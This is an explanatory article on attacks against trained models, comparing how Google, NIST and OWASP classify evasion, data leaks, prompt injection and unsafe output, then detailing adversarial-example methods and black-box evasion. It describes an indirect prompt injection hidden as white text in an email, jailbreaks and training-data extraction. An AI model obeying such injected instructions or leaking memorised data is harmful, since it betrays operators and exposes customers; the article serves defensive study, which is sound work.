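# Security risks in trained AI models: evasion, leaks of sensitive data and unsafe use of model output

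## Which security risks arise in the trained model itself?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data, and only in small part from rules a programmer wrote. Organisations protect models much as they protect other software, by guarding the servers, reviewing the code and restricting access to stored data. Even with these protections in place, an attacker can craft an input that the model misjudges, recover private data from its answers, or use its answers to harm the browser or database that receives them. Google, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, have each classified these risks. They name many of the same attacks but draw the boundaries between risks differently.

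A company's mail system might use two models. A filter delivers or quarantines each incoming message. An assistant, which the company trained further on years of its customer correspondence, summarises messages and drafts replies, and staff read its output on a web page. Security can fail without anyone breaking into a server or stealing a file. The filter might deliver a disguised phishing message, the assistant might repeat a customer's address and account number that it learned in training, and the web page might run code contained in one of the assistant's replies.

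### Scores, tokens and training

The filter is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It gives each message a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of phishing, and the mail software compares the score with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A crude phishing message scores 0.93 and goes to quarantine. The attacker rewords it, and the new version scores 0.41 and reaches an inbox. The company could catch this version by lowering the threshold to 0.4, but that would also raise the filter's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate messages that it marks as phishing.

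The assistant is a language model. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the tokens so far. The software around the model then picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The software usually picks with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

Both models consist largely of parameters, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output, and training sets their values. For a single training example the loss is

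L = −log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer: the right category for the filter, the token that actually came next for the assistant. If p is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and if p is 0.01 it is about 4.6. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Training software then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

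θ ← θ − η∇L

with θ for the parameters and η for the size of the step, and repeats this over a very large number of examples.

Training strengthens any pattern that lowers the loss, including patterns no person would rely on. This makes evasion possible, which means changing an input at the time of use so that the trained model misjudges it. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute a gradient with respect to the input and use it to find the most damaging changes. Training also treats a customer's account number like any other sequence of tokens, so a model can lower its loss on a letter in the training data by storing the account number it contains. Researchers call this memorisation, and extraction means getting the model to reproduce the stored text in its output.

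### Context and prompt injection

A language model's context is all the text it receives for one answer: the operator's instructions, retrieved documents, earlier messages and the user's question. When an assistant summarises an incoming email, that email is part of the context, so its sender has written part of the model's input.

Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a model's context that the model follows as an instruction against the wishes of its operator or user. The injection is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in a document, an email or a website. For example, an email to the company might contain an instruction in white text on a white background to add a certain snippet of code to every summary.

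Databases can also confuse commands with data, but a good remedy exists. In a parameterised query, a program sends the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models receive everything as one sequence of tokens, and OWASP's view is that they have no clean equivalent of the parameterised query, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a software vendor's guide to OWASP's list of risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP advises developers to assume the boundary around a model's instructions will eventually fail, and to limit in advance what the model may do and where its output may go.

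Some definitions of prompt injection are broader than others. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of fifteen risks in the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), counts jailbreaks as one type of prompt injection. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to avoid. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 definition is broader still and covers any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even if a legitimate user typed it and meant no harm.

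### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

A claim that a model is secure means little without a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by these three attributes, as well as by the type of AI system and the stage of its life cycle when the attack occurs.

Attackers differ in how much they know about a model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see answers. Many real cases fall in between, since an attacker may know which publicly available model a product builds on, and Google notes that knowing only the model's family can help an attacker guess which changes to try. Black-box attackers rely on trial and error, which is why OWASP's *Input threats*, a chapter of its AI Exchange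 guide, recommends limiting how often each user may query a model.

For the mail system the threat models look quite different from one another:

- The phisher wants a message delivered. The phisher can change the wording, the layout and the sender's address, but the result must still fool a human being, which rules out most random changes. Knowledge may come from test messages to an account at the same company, or from buying a copy of the same filter.
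- The person after customer data wants text from the training set. A chat box is enough, and so perhaps is the customer's name.
- Whoever wants code to run in an employee's browser needs the assistant to write that code, and can try to arrange this by email, through indirect prompt injection. It helps to know how the web page displays replies.

The attacker's capability deserves the closest attention in any published result. Evasion experiments usually fix a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to an input. A filter that withstands three swapped letters per message may still fail if the attacker replaces the text with a picture of it.

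### How Google, NIST and OWASP draw the lines

Google defines model evasion as "causing a model to produce incorrect inferences by slightly perturbing the prompt input". Sensitive data disclosure is the release of private or confidential data through queries to the model, including memorised training data, users' chat history and the operator's hidden instructions. Inferred sensitive data is a sensitive fact about a person, such as sexual orientation or political affiliation, that the model produces even though its training data did not contain it. Google says such a guess can count as a privacy incident if it turns out to be true, even if the model made it up, but is a problem of factual accuracy if it is false. Insecure model output is output that nobody has properly validated, rewritten or formatted before it reaches other software or the user.

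Google's *SAIF Risk Map* identifies the components where each risk enters, where it becomes visible and where it can be reduced. The components fall into four groups: data, infrastructure, model and application. Poisoning enters through the training data, and theft of a model's files through the infrastructure that stores and serves the model. Google calls evasion, prompt injection and insecure output inherent to AI models. Excessive querying and badly built plugins enter through the application. The two data-leak risks belong to more than one group, because Google traces them to several components and also calls them inherent to models.

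The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues divides the risks differently, first separating predictive AI, which includes classifiers such as the filter, from generative AI, which includes the assistant. It lists evasion under predictive AI, as a violation of integrity. Prompt injection appears only under generative AI, under four of the five headings (availability, integrity, privacy and misuse), because one technique can serve many goals. The March 2025 edition is still current. NIST has posted a notice of an error on the page with the predictive half of the index, but the report's chapters follow the same division, so the error probably does not affect the division.

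OWASP's 2026 Top 10 for large language model (LLM) applications replaced the 2025 list in August. It kept all ten categories but reordered eight and renamed one, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and improper output handling last. Evasion has no entry, which makes sense for a list about language-model applications. OWASP covers evasion in *Input threats*, alongside prompt injection and the extraction of sensitive data.

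| What happens in the mail system | Google | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | OWASP, 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter delivers a disguised phishing message | Model evasion | Evasion (predictive AI) | No entry |
| The assistant repeats customer details from training | Sensitive data disclosure | Data extraction | Sensitive information disclosure |
| The assistant reveals its operator's hidden instructions | Sensitive data disclosure | Prompt extraction | Hidden context exposure |
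| The assistant correctly guesses a customer's politics | Inferred sensitive data | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| An incoming email carries an instruction that the assistant follows | Prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| The web page runs code from a reply | Insecure model output | No separate entry | Improper output handling |

Sources define these risks differently even when they use similar names. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* covers both the model and the application around it, and includes the disclosure of a company's proprietary algorithms. According to Respan, the 2026 text also counts logs, tool calls and the timing of an answer as channels through which data can leak. Only some of the definitions depend on intent. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that involve no adversary, while Google mentions, under evasion,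 a stop sign that a car's vision model misreads because of ordinary wear. That misreading is a hazard but not an attack, because nobody altered the sign on purpose.

Evasion and prompt injection are also hard to separate. In plain evasion, the altered input changes the model's score without containing an instruction. Yet Google classifies text hidden in an image's pixels as evasion, and visible text in an image that gives a model orders as prompt injection. The two attacks seem to differ only in whether the text is visible. NIST's distinction between predictive and generative systems is similarly hard to apply to safeguard classifiers, which screen another model's inputs or outputs. If the company puts one in front of its assistant, a single malicious email has to evade the classifier and then inject an instruction into the language model behind it.

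OWASP's ranking also needs careful reading because it expresses relative priority. Respan reports that for the 2026 edition, the project classified 6,639 incidents and gave that data a quarter of the weight, with the rest going to a vote among practitioners. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, but this does not show that the flaw has become rarer. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP as explaining that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but people who report incidents may also log an injection under its consequence, such as leaked data. The counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

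### Whether unsafe output belongs to the model

Google says insecure output is inherent to AI models "due to their non-deterministic nature". It says the risk appears in the model, but the remedy belongs in the component that handles output. Google also divides responsibility between model creators, who train or develop models, and model consumers, who build products on them. It lists both groups as able to reduce evasion and the two data-leak risks, but only consumers as able to reduce insecure output.

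The employee is exposed because the web page treats the reply as code, so randomness seems the wrong cause to name. The company could remove the deliberate randomness by setting its software to pick the most probable token every time, but an email that induces the assistant to write a script would then do so more reliably. The page would also run the same script if a human clerk typed it into the reply box. If the page displayed every reply as plain text, the script would be harmless whichever model wrote it. The filter's mistake can't be remedied elsewhere in the system like this, because the score will still be 0.41 even if the mail software does everything correctly.

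OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the flaw as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of output before it reaches other components. OWASP names the flaw after the step that needs repair. Google's category is broader and includes a criminal who asks a model for a phishing email and gets one, although no receiving component (the software that interprets a model's output) has failed.

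Google's label still has some merit. Programmers can usually trust the return value of a function they wrote themselves, but they can't rely on a language model's output in the same way, because an outsider who controls part of the context controls part of the output. OWASP similarly compares model output to giving users indirect access to additional functionality. The output is therefore untrustworthy because of the model, although the harm occurs when the application trusts it anyway.

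The label matters most when people divide up the work. A company that reads "inherent to AI models" may reasonably wait for its supplier to ship a better model, but Google's scheme lists no role for the supplier in the repair. In the mail system, whoever maintains the web page is responsible for the repair.

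## How can a small change to an input fool a classifier?

The phisher in the mail system evaded the filter by rewording a message. Most research on evasion uses images, because an image is already a list of numbers and the distance between two such lists is easy to compute. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Each image is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1.

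Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained an ordinary neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units, on this collection. The network correctly classified 94.1% of unaltered test images, a share called its clean accuracy. The researchers then let an attack change each of the 3,072 numbers by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, which people often cannot see. The network correctly classified only 0.7% of the attacked images, a share called its robust accuracy.

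### The attack as an optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as a maximisation:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, δ the change, L the loss that training lowers, and ε the perturbation budget. Every number in x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. With two classes, the predicted label flips once the loss passes 0.69, because the probability of the correct label is then below one half.

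The symbol ‖δ‖ stands for the size of the change, which researchers mostly measure in one of two ways. The maximum change, written L∞, is the largest change to any single number. The Euclidean distance, written L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. (A third measure, L0, counts how many pixels differ.) A budget has to specify which measure it uses, because two changes can be nearly equal by one measure and far apart by another. If an attacker moves all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the Euclidean distance is 1.74. Turning one black pixel white gives 1.73, but its maximum change is 1.0, about 32 times larger. A viewer would probably spot the white pixel and miss the other change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

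The first attack on deep neural networks that classify images posed the problem the other way round. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fixed the wrong answer they wanted and looked for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where f(x) is the label the classifier gives, t the label the attacker wants, and n the number of inputs. The solution is a distance. If the smallest change that turns a given cat into a "truck" has length 0.4, an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 can do it and one with 0.3 cannot.

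This is a targeted attack, since it aims at one wrong label. An untargeted attack accepts any label except the correct one. The two are the same for a phishing filter with two categories, because there is only one wrong label. With ten or a thousand classes, the untargeted attack is easier and its success rates look more impressive. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for the easiest wrong label, a random one and the hardest. They also point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest-label attack doesn't need to change the 20% of inputs it already gets wrong.

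### Why many tiny changes add up

Consider a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so that its score is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. After the change the score is

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

and the attacker controls only the last term. Under a maximum-change budget each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and +ε. The product wᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, so the best possible change is

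δ = ε·sign(w)

and it raises the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). If the weights have average size m, that is εmn. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, drew attention to the n in this product. The budget for each input stays the same however many inputs there are, but the effect on the score grows with their number.

If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 1,000 input values, with weights of size 0.1, then changing one value by 0.01 moves the score by 0.001. If an attacker changes every value by that amount and matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the contributions add up and the score moves by 1.0. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. Both attacks change every value by 0.01, but the one with matched signs moves the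 score about thirty times as far.

A shift of 1.0 is often enough. Suppose the classifier converts its score s to a probability with the usual logistic formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A message with a score of 0.5 then has a phishing probability of 0.62, and an aligned change in the downward direction takes it to 0.38. Random signs would leave it at about 0.61 or 0.63. With 100,000 inputs and the same weights, the aligned change would move the score by 100 and the random one by about 0.3. (This assumes that weights do not shrink as inputs are added, which is a real assumption. If they shrank in proportion, the aligned effect would not grow at all.)

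A neural network is not a weighted sum, but over a small enough distance its loss behaves almost like one:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ·∇L

where ∇L is now the gradient with respect to the input. The gradient takes the place of the weights, and the same reasoning gives

δ = ε·sign(∇L)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation per image. A targeted version makes a desired label more probable by stepping against the gradient of that label's loss. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also describes a version that limits the Euclidean length of the change. It scales the gradient itself to the permitted length, so it changes influential pixels more than others.

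On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the full range from black to white. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. A change this large is visible, but they defend it on the grounds that the digits are almost purely black and white and people can still read them. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph, using a much smaller budget of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

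### Many small steps in place of one

The approximation behind the fast method becomes less accurate further from the starting point, so a single large step may overshoot. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks*, the method produces a classifier error rate of around 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32, presumably on the 0–255 pixel scale. A sixteen-fold increase in the budget should raise the error rate by more than this.

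Projected gradient descent spends the same budget in small steps and checks the direction before each one. The name comes from minimisation, although the attacker is climbing. For a maximum-change budget it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every number by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
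4. Clip. Any number that has moved more than ε from its original value goes back to that limit, and any number below 0 or above 1 goes back to 0 or 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising or the allotted steps run out.

Written as one line,

x ← clip(x + α·sign(∇L(x, y)))

For example, a pixel might have the value 0.50, with a budget of 0.03, a step of 0.01 and a random start that leaves it unchanged. Three steps upward take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, but clipping returns it to 0.53. If changes to other pixels then reverse the gradient's sign for this pixel, the next step lowers it to 0.52. The fast gradient sign method would have moved the pixel to 0.53 in its only step. Crawford and colleagues used 100 steps, each a tenth of the budget.

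The loss has many separate peaks inside the permitted region, so an attack could get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were very similar, with none much higher than the rest. The researchers conjecture that no other method using only gradients will find much higher peaks. The experiment makes this plausible but does not rule out a rare high peak, and the conjecture does not cover other kinds of attack. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. An attacker without the model's parameters cannot compute these gradients directly, but can often use the gradients of a similar model to alter an input and then send that input to the target.

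Carlini and Wagner returned to the search for the smallest change that gives a chosen label. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) states their problem as

minimise D(x, x + δ) subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where C is the classifier and D can be any of the three distances. The difficulty is the condition C(x + δ) = t, which is either true or false and so has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues had already replaced it with a penalty, by minimising

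c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t)

Raising c gives more weight to keeping the change small relative to fooling the classifier, so the attacker tries several values of c and keeps the smallest change that produces the wrong label.

Carlini and Wagner compared different penalties and found that the choice can greatly affect how well an attack does. Their name is now attached to a loss based on differences between logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. In its simplest targeted form such a loss is

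max(0, largest other logit − logit of t)

If "dog" has a logit of 5 and the attacker's choice, "truck", has 2, the loss is 3. Once "truck" has the higher logit, the loss is zero and the rest of the search only makes the change smaller. The ordinary loss −log p never reaches zero, so minimising it keeps increasing the classifier's confidence in "truck", which the attacker may not need. With their three attacks, one for each distance, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried, even on networks with a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In one case, they fooled an ImageNet classifier by changing only the last bit of each pixel.

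### Is local linearity the cause?

These methods find the mistakes but do not explain why ordinary training leaves so many of them so close to inputs the model classifies correctly. Gorton and Lewis write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that researchers have no consensus on the mechanism, and later work has not produced one.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their derivation also explains why networks are vulnerable. Engineers design networks to behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, and in any nearly linear model with enough inputs, small aligned changes can add up to a large change in the output. Simple linear models are just as vulnerable, as they expected. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong under attack. They also expected mistakes to fill broad regions in the damaging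 direction, and examples made for one model to often fool another, because models trained on the same task end up with similar weights. In one test, they compared a deep network's wrong answers with those of two other models, each time using only altered digits that both models in the comparison misread. A linear model gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and a model whose units respond only near particular points did so 54.3% of the time.

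*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and follow a different linear formula in each. The paper found many regions between an image and its adversarial version, and the direction of the fast gradient sign method tends to cross more of them than a random direction does. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, which, taken literally, requires both images to lie in the same region. That conclusion seems too strong, because a curve made of many short straight pieces can still be nearly straight overall, and the count of regions does not measure how much the slope changes from one to the next.

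The attacks themselves provide better evidence. If networks were close to linear over the whole range of allowed changes, a one-step attack would work nearly as well as a hundred-step attack, and it does not. Mądry and colleagues even found damaging changes that point partly against the initial gradient. Tanay and Griffin (2016) give another geometric account in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, arguing that the boundary between two classes can be tilted relative to the data, so that it passes very close to ordinary examples in directions where the data hardly vary.

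The linear account shows that many small weights add up, but it does not explain why training would put weight on patterns that no person can see.

### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that those patterns really do help with classification. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average,

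E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change,

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. A cat's ears and tail would be robust features, while a faint texture might be useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not distinguish between the two kinds. An attacker can then reverse the texture without changing the ears.

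To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a target class, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network put it in that class. They then labelled the image with the target class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

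The new network scored far above 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one would have learned nothing useful from them and scored about 10%. Crawford and colleagues later repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got similar results.

| Training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
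|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most convincing, although its numbers are the smallest. With random targets, a little information about the true class might leak into the visible shapes. Under the fixed rule, every image that looks like a dog has the same wrong label, so a network that learned shapes would misclassify nearly every ordinary test image. A network could reach 33% or 44% accuracy only by relying on something other than shapes.

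The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Different networks trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features in one network should reverse them in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

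Some adversarial examples do not fit this explanation, such as those deliberately made to fool one network but not others of the same design. When Crawford and colleagues trained on relabelled images of this kind, accuracy on ordinary photographs was 11.3% with target labels chosen at random and 7.8% with labels chosen by a fixed rule, so there was essentially nothing to learn from them. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, 85.7% of these examples went back to their original label, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time.

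To measure how common these "adversarial bugs" are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. They measured how far each adversarial change moved the copies' average output, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two real images of the classes concerned. If the average moved by less than 0.1, they counted the change as exploiting something peculiar to the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, such changes made up 64.3% of successful examples at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The feature account therefore seems to explain nearly all successes at 8/255, the budget most CIFAR-10 studies use, but not most of those at 1/255. The 0.1 cut-off is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

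A further experiment suggests that the data explains only part of the vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues made a second training set that kept mainly the features used by a network hardened through adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust network, and they concluded that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset. In the replication, robust accuracy was 42.2% at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the hardened network at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had reverted to non-robust features, so filtering the data evidently did not determine which features it would learn.

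### The geometry of many dimensions

Another family of explanations relies on how distance behaves when each input has thousands of numbers, rather than on features. If an input consists of 3,072 independent numbers drawn from the standard bell curve, a typical input lies about 55 from the centre, and two typical inputs lie about 78 apart. But the average distance from an input to a flat boundary through the centre is only 0.8, because that distance depends on only one of the 3,072 directions.

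Curving the boundary of the region where a classifier makes mistakes does not move that region farther from other inputs. Mathematicians have proved that, when points follow a bell curve, no region of a given probability is farther from the other points than one with a flat boundary. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of such inputs, at least half of all inputs lie within about 2.3 standard deviations of a mistake. On this view, any classifier with an appreciable error rate has adversarial examples close to most of its inputs, however its designers trained it.

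The argument holds for the bell curve, but the 3,072 numbers in a photograph are far from independent. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and photographs of one class vary in perhaps ten or twenty independent ways. Ilyas and colleagues object that such theories often fail to capture what happens in practice. In addition, all CIFAR-10 classifiers take the same 3,072 inputs, yet their robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 ranges from zero to more than 70%, so the number of inputs cannot explain the difference between them.

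### The March 2026 account

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also give a geometric explanation, but they base it on the classifier rather than the input space. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They argue that this manifold spreads in so many directions that it passes close to every image, including images of other classes.

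They sampled the set by starting from an image of random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence in, say, "cat" passed 90%. From many such samples they computed an effective number of dimensions, the participation ratio

d = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

where each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. If all the variation lies along one direction, d is 1, and if it is equal in all directions, d is n.

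For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, the dimension d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. On ImageNet, d was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for the network and about 20 for photographs. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave a much lower estimate for the CIFAR-10 network (at least 500, compared with about 20 for photographs), but this method underestimates large dimensions.

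Their account predicts that more robust networks should have class regions of lower dimension, and that these regions should lie further from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, none of which had been trained with dimension in mind. Even the most robust network had a participation ratio of about 250. In a few classes of the most robust networks, where the ratio was about 80 to 140, samples that started as noise became recognisable horses, dogs and deer. In nearly all other cases, the samples still looked like noise.

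Salvatore and colleagues argue that the rival accounts cannot explain this pattern. If vulnerability came only from non-robust features, they say, a robust network would ignore those features but would not need to compress its whole class region.

The measurements have a weakness, because random noise already has a participation ratio of about 3,072. A fragile network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change, so its samples are still almost pure noise and will score close to 3,072 whatever the class region is like. A robust network needs a large change, which removes much of the noise. The sampling may therefore partly explain why dimension is linked to robustness and to distance. A control experiment with CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, is consistent with this explanation, since a string of random letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom". One could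 test the explanation by letting the samples keep changing after they pass 90% and seeing whether the dimension stays high.

If confidence changes smoothly with the input, any image just above 90% confidence can move slightly in every direction and stay above 90%. Strictly, then, the region above 90% has all 3,072 dimensions in every network, robust or not. The participation ratio describes how the samples spread, and it is less clear what this implies about the distance from a photograph to the nearest image that the network misclassifies. Still, any full explanation has to account for the noise images that a network confidently labels "cat".

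Gorton and Lewis instead propose superposition as the cause: a network stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap and a change aimed at one disturbs others. In very small networks, they could control either robustness or overlap by altering the other. In a realistic image network, they report only that adversarial training changed the overlap, so it remains unclear whether overlap causes vulnerability at full scale.

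### Why text is different

Nobody can make a word 3% larger. A text classifier looks up a list of numbers, an embedding, for each token, and the attacker can compute a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step away from the embedding of "urgent" almost never lands on the embedding of another word. The attacker has to replace whole tokens, and the gradient only helps to choose which. Replacing token a with token b changes the loss by roughly

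(e_b − e_a)·∇L

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and ∇L is the gradient at that position. Since the jump is large, the estimate may be poor, so the attacker runs the model on the most promising replacements to check. Trying everything is expensive. A message of 100 words with ten possible substitutes for each has about 162 million versions that differ from it in exactly three words.

The budget is also harder to define for text. Counting changed words, as one would count changed pixels, doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" to "your account will be closed" changes one word but reverses the meaning. Writing "acc0unt" for "account" leaves the meaning clear to a reader, yet may give the classifier entirely different tokens. Carlini and Wagner note that each domain needs its own measure of distance. In their example of malicious software, the altered program has to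 evade the detector and still do its damage. Similarly, a phishing message has to keep a working link and a believable story. No formula checks this, so experiments on text rely on people or another model to judge whether the meaning is preserved.

Some of these explanations fit text better than others. Changing only three words leaves little room for thousands of tiny effects to add up. The explanation based on predictive features seems to fit better, since a filter may well have learned that certain greetings and signatures are typical of legitimate mail, and a phisher can copy them. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that language models have an equivalent of the noise images, a vast number of gibberish sequences that lead to any given next token, but they did not measure it.

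Real attackers may not care whether an input stays close to an original. Carlini and Wagner mention hidden voice commands, which are recordings that a speech recogniser can transcribe but people cannot understand. They do not count these as adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the recordings need not resemble any original. Similarly, when a phisher fools a filter with a message written from scratch, there is no original from which to measure the size of the change.

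## Does evasion work against systems in use?

Gradient attacks need the model's parameters, which companies rarely give to outsiders. A phisher attacking a mail filter might see its score, but more often learns only whether a message arrived. An attacker in this position can prepare the attack on a different model, estimate the gradient from the target's scores, or search for an input that evades the target using only its decisions.

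### Attacking without the parameters

OWASP notes that a transfer attack, which uses the gradients of a substitute model trained on similar data, may need no queries to the target. However, many of the altered inputs fail against the target. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) measured this drop in success on Magika, a neural network that Google uses to identify file types. Using the model's own parameters, they fooled it on 90% of files by changing at most ten bytes. Changes computed on one retrained copy of the model fooled another copy only 35% of the time. When they trained many copies and searched for changes that fooled all of them at once, they came close to the success rate of the direct attack. The test favoured the attacker, because the copies shared the target's design and were trained on similar data.

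If the target returns scores, the attacker can convert them into a loss and measure how the loss reacts to a small change h in one input:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a change to input i alone. Estimating the gradient takes two queries per input, so one gradient for a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 numbers takes 6,144 queries, and an attack of a hundred steps takes more than 600,000. Practical methods use fewer queries by changing all the inputs at once in random directions and averaging the results, or by fitting a statistical model that predicts which change to try next.

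Some systems return only a decision. An attacker who wants a picture of a cat labelled "truck" can start by blending it with a real picture of a truck. The attacker tests the halfway blend, then repeatedly tests the midpoint of whichever half contains the change of label. Ten queries locate the point where the label changes to within a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. The attacker then makes small random changes that bring the blend closer to the cat, keeping each change only if the model still labels the result "truck". NIST (2025) describes the first such method, the Boundary Attack, as a random walk of this kind. Later methods use the same yes-or-no answers to estimate a gradient.

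NIST says recent decision-only attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. OWASP estimates that evasion without knowledge of the model takes thousands of queries, but only tens for adversarial patches, which are changes confined to a small area. Both estimates are rules of thumb rather than figures for a particular product.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors that return scores. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to rewrite the underlying code, without changing how the pages looked, until seven detectors each gave a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams managed this for every page and every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries in total.

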